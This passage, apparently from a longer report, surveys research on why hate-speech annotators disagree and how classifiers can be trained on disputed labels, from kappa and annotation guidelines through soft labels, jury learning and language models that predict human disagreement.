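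But kappa is very sensitive to a few mistakes when a category is rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a study of posts from Myanmar, gives an extreme example. If a batch of 100 posts contains one hateful post, and one annotator finds it while the other misses it, they agree on 99% of the posts, but kappa is zero.

The same thing happens outside hate speech research. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinary eye specialists who examined 60 dogs for a defect that would rule out breeding. They agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they both passed almost every dog. Kowalska and colleagues then altered the data so that the shared verdicts were split almost evenly between passes and fails, but kept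 the number of disagreements at seven. Kappa rose to 0.77. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters*, all measures of this type can be low despite high raw agreement, so using a version for three or more annotators does not avoid the problem.

### Agreement in the Twitter annotation

Tonneau and colleagues had 36 annotators label their 540,000 tweets, with three native speakers for each of eight languages and three people for each of four English-speaking countries. They marked every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, where "offensive" meant abusive language that did not target a protected group. Kappa was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. For about half of the tweets, the annotators also recorded whether the tweet was a scam and whether it contained adult content. Averaged across the eight languages, kappa was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for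 adult content, although raw agreement was above 97% for both.

Low agreement does not seem to be a reliable sign that a category is subjective. Of the three categories, annotators agreed least on scams. Whether a tweet is a scam depends on what its author intends, which annotators may find hard to tell, but they seldom disagree because they hold different values about fraud. Adult content, which included "strongly suggestive" material, seems to leave more room for personal standards, yet annotators agreed on it much more. Tonneau and colleagues say agreement on scams was low because scams are rare and harder to label consistently.

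Kappa for a single category also varied widely between samples. For adult content it was 0.92 in Turkish but 0.34 in the Nigerian sample. The two samples had different tweets, different rates of adult content and a different set of three annotators, so the gap is little evidence that judgements of adult content are more subjective in Nigeria.

The 0.50 covers three labels at once, and offensive tweets are much more common than hateful ones, so it does not measure how well people agreed about hate in particular.

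Kappa can be moderate even when every post has a clear right answer and annotators rarely make mistakes. Suppose 1% of posts clearly belong to a category, the rest clearly don't, and two annotators each mislabel a random 1% of posts. Their kappa will be about 0.49. If half of the posts belonged to the category, the same error rate would give a kappa of about 0.96. A low kappa is therefore good evidence that individual labels in the category are unreliable, but weak evidence that the question has no right answer. A high kappa doesn't prove that a question is factual either, since annotators who share a prejudice will also agree.

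The final labels in the Twitter data came from the annotators' votes and a review by Tonneau, who checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful and corrected the label where necessary. This made the labels more consistent with Twitter's policy, as Tonneau understood it.

### Mistakes, vague instructions, missing context and values

Annotators can disagree for several reasons, and kappa does not distinguish between them. Sometimes one has made a mistake. To guard against carelessness, Tonneau and colleagues hid four tweets with known answers in every batch of 2,500, and an annotator who got them wrong had to redo the whole batch. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* suggests also checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, for example by showing someone the same post twice. A person who gives two different answers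 was probably not expressing a settled view. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because people can misread a post in the same way twice.

The instructions may also be vague. Khurana and colleagues give the example of labelling names in a text that begins "Berlin decided". Unless the instructions cover such cases, some careful annotators will label Berlin as a place and others as an organisation.

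Annotators may disagree even when their instructions are clear. A post may be ambiguous because context is missing, or polyphonic because people with different values can validly judge it differently. It can also be both, as with "Wow, they are such a great community". This may be sincere or sarcastic, and people who agree that it is sarcastic may still disagree about how serious the insult is.

How to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. If three annotators make occasional random mistakes, taking the majority's label works well because two of them will rarely make the same mistake on the same post. Clearer instructions help with a case like Berlin, and reading the rest of the thread may show annotators what a sarcastic post meant. None of these remedies resolves a difference in values, where a majority vote shows only which view was more common among the people who happened to label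 the post.

These reasons are difficult to tell apart in practice. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Sandri and colleagues found that subjectivity was the dominant source of disagreement about offensive language. But they classified the texts, so they had to infer from each tweet why its annotators had disagreed. A better test is to change one thing, such as the instructions, and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

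### Changing the instructions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They distinguish two ways of asking for labels. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own view, as a survey does. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply a view that somebody has written down, whether or not they share it.

The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two judged whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, one using detailed guidelines and the other only a short definition.

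| What the annotators received | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Since the groups were assigned at random and labelled the same tweets, the guidelines are the best explanation for the jump in agreement. The low kappa in the first group was therefore not a fixed property of the tweets. The short definition did not help, so agreeing on one sentence about what hate speech is is evidently not enough to make people label posts alike. The posts that people disagreed about after reading it did not differ systematically from those the first group disagreed about, which suggests that they fell back on their own views.

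The 0.78 figure shows that people can agree on what the guidelines require, but it doesn't measure whether they think the guidelines are right. Annotators can apply a rule consistently even if they disagree with it.

Röttger and colleagues think the choice of method depends on its purpose. A platform that wants to enforce its policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. They complain that most datasets are neither, because their creators never decided which they wanted. In a prescriptive project, disagreement is a sign that annotators have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. In a descriptive project, it may be what the researcher wants to measure, although some of it will still come from carelessness.

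Another advantage of prescriptive guidelines is that outsiders can read them and object. But somebody has to choose which view to write into them, and no guidelines can cover every post. The guidance for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

Tonneau and colleagues also used prescriptive annotation, but their kappa of 0.50 is not comparable with the 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues reported. Tonneau and colleagues used ordinary tweets from a single day, which contain very little hate speech, while Röttger and colleagues took their texts from a collection made for hate speech research. The Twitter annotators also chose from three labels instead of two.

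Changing the question may also raise agreement. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, studied hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. In an early trial, they asked annotators for a single overall judgement, and kappa was 0.175. They then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement on the combined result rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. This was not a controlled comparison, so the new questions may not explain the whole increase.

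Splitting the task also showed that annotators disagreed more about whether a comment was negative (alpha of 0.43 to 0.49) than about whether it concerned immigration (0.57 to 0.59). Despite the remaining disagreement, an expert who relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the earlier labels matched the majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those on which the annotators had been unanimous.

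Practice may have a similar effect. In the Myanmar study, pairs of annotators labelled the same posts independently, and their average agreement rose from about 69% to 93% over four rounds. So at least some of the early disagreement cannot have come from fixed differences in values.

### What annotators believe

When researchers ask for personal views, the answers depend partly on who is giving them. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five contained swear words, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

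Ratings of the anti-Black posts correlated strongly with people's attitudes. The more people denied racial inequality or resented minorities, the less racist they found the posts, with a correlation of −0.57 (0 means no linear relationship, and −1 a perfect inverse one). People who thought offensive speech should be free from censorship also rated the posts as less racist (−0.47), as did conservatives (−0.44). Those who believed hate speech does harm rated them as more racist (0.53).

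The annotators' race mattered less. Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive on average (3.85 out of 5, against 3.59 for white participants), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found those posts or in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. A racially mixed group of annotators therefore won't necessarily have a mix of attitudes.

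Sap and colleagues ran another study that was closer to ordinary annotation, because fifteen hand-picked posts are not many. In it, 173 people labelled 571 posts, with six people labelling each post. Again, people with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist and less offensive, though fewer of the other links were statistically significant. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Both studies were confined to the United States, and correlations alone cannot prove that an attitude caused a rating.

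They also cannot show that everyone's rating was equally valid. One of the 15 posts read "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". If someone who resents Black people sees no racism in this, their attitude may explain the rating without justifying it. Correlations cannot settle whether their view is a valid perspective on the post, because that is a moral question.

Annotators from different countries also label posts differently. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared labels that people from several countries gave to the same English posts. Because any two groups of people will disagree to some extent, the researchers also sorted the annotators into random groups 100,000 times and measured how well these groups agreed. Agreement between countries was 2.62 standard deviations below the average for random groups, a gap that chance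 would rarely produce. Labels were more alike among countries where English is the main native language than among the others.

### Where people draw the line

People may agree about what a post means and how bad it is but disagree about how bad a post must be to count as hate speech. Muhumuza and colleagues looked for this in HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed about 950 posts in the test set. For 405 of these (42.6%), nobody chose "normal", and they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. Under a policy like Twitter's, which prohibits hate speech but not offensive language in general, this distinction decides whether a post breaks the rules.

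Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement concentrates at the boundary between offensive and hateful posts, but the evidence is less clear than they suggest. In 57.4% of disputes, at least one annotator thought the post was normal. The researchers also point out that annotators disagreed on 68% of offensive posts, against 51% of hateful posts and 36% of normal ones. But "offensive" lies between the other two labels, so we would expect more disagreement there even if annotators only made random mistakes.

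The overlap in the words that annotators highlighted is better evidence. For 58% of the pairs who chose different labels at the boundary, the words both annotators highlighted made up at least half of all the words either highlighted. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation for many of their disagreements.

Two annotators who rank posts identically can still have a low kappa if they use different thresholds for hate speech. Suppose both rank 100 posts from least to most hateful in the same order, but one flags the worst 10 and the other the worst 30. They agree on 80 posts, but kappa is only about 0.41.

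Kappa for a whole dataset also conceals whether people differ slightly or have split into opposing camps. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an "opposition index" for individual posts that people have rated on a scale:

opposition index = 2 × (the smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − the middle share)

The low, middle and high shares are the proportions of annotators whose ratings fall in each part of the scale. The index is 1 if half of the annotators choose the low end and half choose the high end. It is 0 if either end gets no ratings, however much the other ratings vary.

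One tweet joked that Donald Trump would love April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. Three of six annotators called it offensive, which gives a disagreement index of 1. Another tweet criticised men who call their girlfriends by insulting names, and repeated the insults. Two of five annotators called it offensive, which gives an index of 0.8. Those two may have been reacting to the words themselves, while the other three considered why the author used them.

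### Disagreement within a community

People often suggest that members of the targeted group should decide whether a post is hateful, since they know best what an insult means. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether group members agree with each other. They recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Each person labelled 100 posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed: the n-word, the f-word for gay men or the b-word. Six to nine people labelled each set.

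Agreement between annotators was low on every question. Krippendorff's alpha was highest, at 0.33, for whether a use of the b-word was derogatory. It was between 0.05 and 0.18 for what kind of reclamation, if any, a post showed.

Annotators disagreed partly because they saw only the text, without its context. One tweet called women the b-word and said they "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who made the album *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. Some posts with the f-slur were about cigarettes, the word's meaning in British slang, and some with the b-word were about dogs.

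The researchers asked annotators whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and then if the author did not. People's answers often changed, and for the n-word and the f-word they were generally less willing to have the post reported if its author belonged to the group. But annotators still disagreed with each other when they knew this about the author. With an author from the group, alpha was 0.17 for the n-word and the f-word and 0.20 for the b-word.

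When the author of a post containing the n-word was from outside the group, alpha was −0.06. Lopsided answers may again be part of the reason. If nearly everyone would report such a post, even a few dissenting answers can push alpha to zero or below.

The study was small, and Chance and colleagues do not claim that their participants represent anyone else. They also did not train the annotators, so some of the disagreement may come from different understandings of the questions. Still, the study is a useful warning against treating the labels of one or two members of a community as the community's view. In interviews, annotators connected their interpretations to their own upbringing and experiences, which people of the same race or sexuality may not share.

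### Agreement between political opponents

*Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that Americans' views on hate speech mostly do not divide neatly along party lines. In December 2023, the researchers asked 3,357 people in the United States what they would do about certain posts if they ran a social media platform. They randomly varied whether the posts targeted Black people, Jews, Palestinians or white people, and how severe the posts were, from criticism to incitement. They also varied the political party and social position of the person posting.

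Democrats and Republicans had similar priorities. Both were more likely to act against posts targeting Black people or Jews than against posts targeting white people, and both were more likely to act as the language became more severe. Neither side was harsher on posts by the other party's supporters. The main difference was that Democrats, but not Republicans, prioritized posts targeting Palestinians over posts targeting white people.

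The parties disagreed about how much to remove. Democrats were usually 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to remove a post, and the gap reached 25 points for dehumanising language. This resembles the case of the two annotators who rank posts in the same order but set different thresholds.

Participants also misjudged their opponents. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove posts against white people and underestimated how often they would remove posts against Black people. Republicans underestimated how willing Democrats were to remove posts against white people and Jews. The belief that hate speech is hopelessly subjective may come partly from people overestimating how much the other side's standards differ from their own.

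These findings are compatible with the annotation results, because Solomon and colleagues compared the averages of large groups, and two parties can have similar averages while their members disagree among themselves. Roughly 40 to 45% of participants' decisions were against removal, whichever group the posts targeted. The researchers also chose the severity of the posts in advance, so the experiment measures people's priorities better than their ability to recognise hate speech in an unclear post. It covered only four target groups.

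Moreover, the participants were deciding whether to remove posts, not whether the posts were hateful. Misinformation is less contentious to classify than hate speech, but Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) found in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* that even when Republicans agreed that a headline was false, they were only half as likely as Democrats to say that platforms should remove it. If hate speech works the same way, annotators could agree on which posts are hateful and still disagree about which to remove.

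## How disagreement becomes a training target

A classifier needs a training target for each post, even when annotators disagreed about it. Developers usually use the majority's label. A post that two of three annotators called hateful then gets the same label as one that all three called hateful, and the classifier receives no information about who dissented or how often they do so.

### How easily a majority changes

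Suppose 60% of people would call a certain post hateful, and a developer asks three people chosen at random. The probability that all three say "hateful" is 0.6³, or 0.216. The probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority label is therefore "hateful" 64.8% of the time. If a second panel of three labelled the same post, its majority label would differ from the first panel's 46% of the time.

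Larger panels are more consistent, but only slightly so until they are very large. A panel of five would choose "hateful" 68% of the time, and it would take about a hundred people to reach 98%. Panel size matters much less when nearly everyone agrees. If 90% of people would call a post hateful, a panel of three would label it hateful 97% of the time. Disputed posts are therefore the most likely to be labelled by chance.

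Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that this also makes the training data inconsistent. Two posts containing the same offensive phrase may go to different annotators and get opposite labels. The classifier then learns from contradictory labels, even though each annotator may have been consistent.

### A ceiling on agreement

A bigger panel makes the label more stable, but 40% of people still think it is wrong. A classifier that gives one verdict per post can agree with only one side, so its agreement with individual judgements on any post can't exceed the share of people on the larger side. The average of that share over all posts is the classifier's maximum overall agreement.

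If people are unanimous about 70% of posts and split 60/40 on the other 30%, no classifier that gives each post a single label can match a randomly chosen person's judgement more than 88% of the time (0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 60%). A standard test would not reveal this limit, because it uses the majority's label as the answer key, and a classifier that always predicts that label scores 100%.

Reaching the ceiling doesn't prove that a classifier is useful. If the posts everyone agrees on are all harmless, and most people would also call the disputed ones harmless, a program that always answers "not hateful" also scores 88%. Tests therefore need to measure precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags).

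### Scoring classifiers against individual people

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much disagreement affects real scores. Its main example is a collection of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. Four to ten people had judged whether each comment was toxic, a broader category than hate speech.

They did not want to penalise a classifier for annotators' slips, so they tried to estimate each annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they judged the same comment many times without remembering their earlier answers. Some annotators had labelled a comment twice. If each label has a probability *p* of differing from the person's primary label, two labels from the same person contradict each other when exactly one of them is a slip:

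contradiction rate = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Solving this for *p* gives the rate of slips. On comments that 55 to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies that about 18% of labels were slips. Removing the slips turns a 60/40 split into roughly 65/35, because slips make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. The researchers then drew ten labels per comment from the corrected split and scored the classifier against each one.

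| | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real classifier, scored against majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real classifier, scored against individual views | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Perfect predictor of the majority, scored against individual views | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. By this measure the problem is far from solved, though it had looked almost solved. The last row shows why, as even a program that always predicts the majority's view correctly misses half of the judgements that a comment is toxic, because most people found those comments acceptable.

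Disagreement explains only some of the real classifier's errors, however. Its precision was 0.514, while a perfect predictor of the majority would have reached 0.774, so many of its flags were wrong by the majority's standards too. A ROC AUC above 0.734 may also be possible, because that figure is for a program that only answers yes or no. A program that ranked comments by the share of people who object to them could do better.

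The correction also depends on how one estimates slips. For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues infer them from patterns in how similar annotators answer. With this method, the perfect predictor scores 0.806 on the Jigsaw data, but both estimates are still far below 1. The same correction made little difference on a task with clearer answers, in which people had to say which meaning of a word a sentence used. There, a perfect predictor of the majority still agreed with 99.7% of individual views.

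### From correcting annotators to soft labels

Researchers originally treated disagreement as a question of who was right. According to *Beyond Consensus*, many later methods build on a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The model assumes that every item has one true but hidden label, and it estimates these labels and each annotator's error rates together. It gives more weight to annotators whose answers fit the estimated labels.

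This works better than a simple vote when some annotators are careless. But an annotator who consistently recognises an insult that the others miss also appears to make many errors, so the model may give her labels less weight in the cases where she knows more.

A soft label avoids having to decide who was right. It records the share of annotators who chose each option, so a post that two of three people called hateful gets a label of 0.67. During training, the classifier predicts a share for each post, and a formula called cross-entropy measures how far off it is:

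loss = −[q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

Here *q* is the share of annotators who said "hateful" and *p* is the classifier's prediction. The loss is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For the post with a label of 0.67, a prediction of 0.67 has a loss of 0.64, and a prediction of 0.99 has a loss of 1.54. With a majority label, *q* would be 1, and the same two predictions would have losses of 0.41 and 0.01. So training on majority labels rewards the classifier for being nearly certain about a post its annotators disagreed about.

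Soft labels are also less distorted on average. If 80% of people would call each of many similar posts hateful, panels of three will label about 90% of the posts hateful by majority vote, and a classifier trained on those labels will overestimate how many people find such posts hateful. The average soft label will be close to 80%.

Any single soft label is still crude, because three annotators can only produce shares of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and a careless answer changes the share as much as a considered one. A predicted share of 60% also does not show which people object, and a platform still needs a cut-off to decide whether to remove a post.

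### A separate output for each annotator

A developer can keep track of who disagrees by training a classifier to predict each annotator's labels separately. Researchers call approaches that preserve differing judgements perspectivism. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested this approach on the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators labelled the corpus, giving each post about three labels.

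Their best model first converts a post into a list of 768 numbers that represent its content. This part of the model is the same for all annotators. Eighteen small output layers, one per annotator, then use the numbers to predict each annotator's label. The training loss adds up the errors only for the annotators who labelled the post. For each new post, the model predicts eighteen labels, which a developer can count as votes or combine in some other way.

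The majority of the predicted labels matched the human majority slightly better than the predictions of a model trained on majority labels did. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 59.5, compared with 57.3. Training took only about two minutes longer. Training eighteen separate models took seven times as long and gave a lower F1 score of 53.5, since each model could learn from only one person's labels.

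The improvement in F1 is small, and the spread of the predictions may be the more useful result. It tracked human disagreement better than the usual ways of estimating a classifier's uncertainty, and on average it was more than three times as large when the model's verdict was wrong than when it was right. A platform could therefore use it to choose posts for human review, though it would not catch every mistake. Some of the model's errors were embarrassing. All the annotators who saw "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hateful, but only 44% of the predicted labels were "hateful", so the model did not flag it.

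The method needs a fair number of labels from every annotator. In a second dataset, about emotions, some of the 82 annotators had given so few positive labels that their outputs had nothing to learn from. The separate outputs did worse than ordinary training on four of that dataset's six emotions. The method also has no output for anyone who did not label the training data.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator of a classifier decide whose views count. It uses 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The annotators also gave details such as their gender, race and political affiliation.

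The operator first specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men, or a jury that includes three Black conservatives. The system then randomly picks annotators who fit that description. It predicts how each would rate the new comment by combining a representation of the text with what it has learned about that annotator and the groups they belong to, much as a streaming service predicts what a viewer will think of a film. It averages the twelve predicted ratings, repeats the process 100 times with different jurors, and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. The operator can also ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

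The predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone. A version given only the annotators' group memberships was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individual annotators. This fits the finding that members of one community often disagree about the same slur. The gain was largest for Black annotators, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

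The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to compose juries. In the 16 juries they analysed, the proportion of people who were not white was 2.9 times that among the annotators of the original dataset. An average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from those of the standard classifier, and the comments with changed verdicts were more disputed than the rest. Some of these changes may not be due to who sat on the juries, because the jury system is also more accurate than the standard classifier at predicting the same people's ratings. A comparison with a jury that matched the original annotators would have separated the two effects.

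The jurors are also only predictions of how annotators would respond. The annotators themselves never read the comment or discuss it with each other, and someone who labelled 20 comments for a research project did not agree to judge millions more. The operator has to hold sensitive information about annotators and could fill a jury with people who share a prejudice. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries.

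### Separating severity from strictness

In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from educational testing to deal with annotators who rank posts alike but set different thresholds. Examiners use it to separate the quality of an essay from the harshness of whoever marked it.

They replaced the single question "is this hate speech?" with ten narrower ones, and 11,143 people answered them about a total of 50,070 comments. Each person rated 26 comments, six of which came from a shared reference set that helped to make the annotators comparable. For a question with only two possible answers, the model can be written like this:

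log(odds of a "yes") = severity of the comment − difficulty of the question − annotator's threshold

People readily answer "yes" to an easy question, but an annotator with a high threshold needs a more severe comment before doing so. Suppose a comment has a severity of 1 and the question a difficulty of 0. An annotator with a threshold of 2 has log-odds of 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, which is a 27% chance of answering "yes". For an annotator with a threshold of −1, the log-odds are 2 and the chance is 88%. The model predicts that these two will usually disagree, so their disagreement does not count as an error. It estimates severity, difficulty and threshold from the whole set of answers.

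The result is a continuous scale from supportive speech through neutral remarks to calls for genocide. The researchers trained a classifier to answer the ten questions and converted its answers into a position on the scale. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those from the human ratings. Training a classifier to predict the position directly did almost as well, so the method helps mainly by cleaning up the labels.

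A single threshold per person cannot describe every disagreement, because two equally strict annotators may rank the same comments differently. One may react strongly to attacks on Christians and little to attacks on Muslims, while the other does the reverse. Kennedy and colleagues also removed annotators whose answers seemed poor, partly on the basis of how well those answers fitted the model. This sensibly guards against people who click at random, but it could also exclude a thoughtful person with unusual views. A scale also has no natural point at which hate speech begins, so somebody has to choose one.

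### What the newer experiments found

Researchers have since tested these ideas on many more datasets, partly through a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements. The second, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), concentrated on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech and misogyny. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. They could predict the share of annotators who would choose each label, the answers of particular annotators, or both.

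The organisers stopped scoring entries by cross-entropy because earlier work had shown that it can rank predictions in counterintuitive ways. For ratings on a scale, they instead used a distance measure that reflects how far apart two answers are. Under this measure, if everyone rates a reply 1 out of 6 for sarcasm, predicting 2 is a smaller error than predicting 6.

Several teams gave a language model examples of an annotator's past answers and asked it to predict the next one. Two predicted individual answers first, then added them up to get the overall split. But the best predictions of the split on irony came from a team that fine-tuned XLM-R, a much older kind of model.

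Results on hate speech itself have been less encouraging. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers on HateXplain, the dataset in which three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. One classifier learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had separate outputs for 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged those outputs to get a verdict.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
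|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when annotators disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputes between "hateful" and "offensive" | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on those disputes | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Keeping the disagreement in the training data did not make the classifiers more accurate on disputed posts, but it did make them less confident when they were wrong, which is useful if a platform sends uncertain cases to a person. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem must be fixed earlier, by changing how researchers collect labels, and propose replacing the line between "offensive" and "hateful" with a graded scale of harm.

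The low accuracy is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because the labels used to score them on the disputed posts came from a vote of three people. If 60% of the public would call each of a set of posts hateful, and a panel of three split two to one on each, a classifier that always predicted the public's majority view would match the panel's majority only 60% of the time. These classifiers reached about that level. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from the classifiers and how much from the labels. Soft labels are meant to help a model predict how people split, but the experiment did not measure how well the soft-label model did this.

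In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) sorted annotators into a few clusters by how often they agreed with each other, and trained one output per cluster. For example, they sorted eleven annotators of Nigerian Pidgin posts into three clusters. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, including hate speech in African languages, this worked better than using either majority labels or one output per annotator. But the test was again how well the combined verdict matched the majority's label. Grouping annotators seems to be a good way to predict the majority's label, but that is different from representing the people who disagree with it.

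*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets by hiding some of each annotator's ratings and measuring how well the algorithms predicted them. Annotators who often disagreed with others were harder to predict. The number of ratings a person had contributed made no significant difference, so collecting more labels from dissenters may not be enough to fix the problem.

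This is awkward for perspectivism, because its models are supposed to represent the people with uncommon views whom majority vote ignores. These models may still serve dissenters better than majority vote does. A model can predict dissenters less accurately than other people and still do better than a classifier that assumes everyone thinks alike, as the smaller errors for Black annotators in jury learning suggest.

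### Can a language model predict the split?

All these methods need several labels per post, which are expensive. Language models are trained on many arguments about what is offensive, so a developer might instead prompt one to estimate what share of annotators would call a post hateful.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 60 set-ups, using posts from the Gab Hate Corpus and data on emotions and on the helpfulness of chatbot answers. The models received the original annotation guidelines and an instruction to consider why people might disagree. Asking for a percentage worked much better than asking for a verdict ten times and counting the answers. A model that gives the same verdict ten times may still be able to predict that people are divided.

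The researchers also compared ordinary chat models with "reasoning" models that developers had trained on problems with a single checkable answer, such as those in mathematics. The reasoning models' percentages were closer slightly more often on a random sample of posts, but on the most disputed items they were closer in only 18% of the matched comparisons. Asking an ordinary chat model to think step by step usually helped, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the cause. Ni and colleagues suspect the training, which rewards a model for settling on one answer. They tested models from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

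A developer can also train a model to report divided opinion. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) had a model give a label, an explanation and a confidence score, and rewarded it for matching its confidence to the share of annotators who agreed with the label. If three of five people call a text offensive, the model gets the full reward for answering "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6, but only 65% of the reward with a confidence of 0.95. The training brought confidence closer to human disagreement without making the labels less accurate.

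Calling this number "confidence" is a little misleading. A model can have strong evidence that opinion is split 60/40, or it can have too little evidence to predict what people think because it does not recognise a slang word. A moderator would want to know which applies, because more information would help only in the second case.

It is also hard to tell from general features of a text whether people will disagree about it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examines features such as length and hedging, and conjectures that predicting disagreement requires attention to where each task draws its boundaries. For hate speech, that would mean knowing the particular rule and which kinds of cases it leaves open.

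### Whose judgement to reproduce

Even a perfect prediction of how every person would judge a post would not settle what a platform should do with it, because someone still has to decide whose judgement the system should reproduce. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who worked on both the toxicity re-scoring and jury learning, told the *Stanford Daily*, "People have differing views, and it matters who we imitate." With majority vote and soft labels, the developer makes this decision when recruiting annotators, often without anyone noticing that it is a decision. Jury learning makes the decision explicit but leaves it to the operator.

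There is a good case for one fixed standard. A platform usually has to remove a post for everyone or leave it up for everyone, so it applies a single standard even if it hasn't written one down. Writing it down at least lets users and critics see it. A fixed standard also gives the developer a reason to overrule annotators whose labels reflect prejudice. A model trained to imitate those labels would reproduce the prejudice.

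Practical considerations support the same conclusion. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Joseph Seering, a Stanford researcher, told Huo that AI moderators generally perform better when they focus on specific, well-defined behaviour. Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could use juries to avoid taking a position on policy and escape blame for its decisions.

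The case for many standards is that users may reject a single one, even if annotators apply it consistently, and that communities have different needs. A forum for gay men may welcome a reclaimed slur that a news site would remove from its comments. A model that has learned many people's views could serve both sites without a new dataset for each, and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that international platforms could adapt one model to local values in this way. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, a moderator who consults the wrong people may unknowingly allow content that drives some members away.

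The case for many standards is strong where a community sets its own rules. It is weaker for platform-wide penalties, because people should be able to know a rule before a platform punishes them for breaking it. But a platform with one rule still has good reason to keep every annotator's label. If annotators who have studied the same guidelines disagree about a post, the rule may not settle that case, and keeping only the majority label would hide this from the people who could rewrite the rule.

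## How language models apply a written rule, and where they differ

A classifier trained on labels has to infer the annotators' rule from the posts they labelled, so a platform that changes its policy needs new labels and more training. Policy-as-prompt avoids this by giving a language model the written rule as an instruction. But the model may not apply the rule as its writers meant it, and it will still judge posts even without a rule.

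### From labelled examples to a written policy

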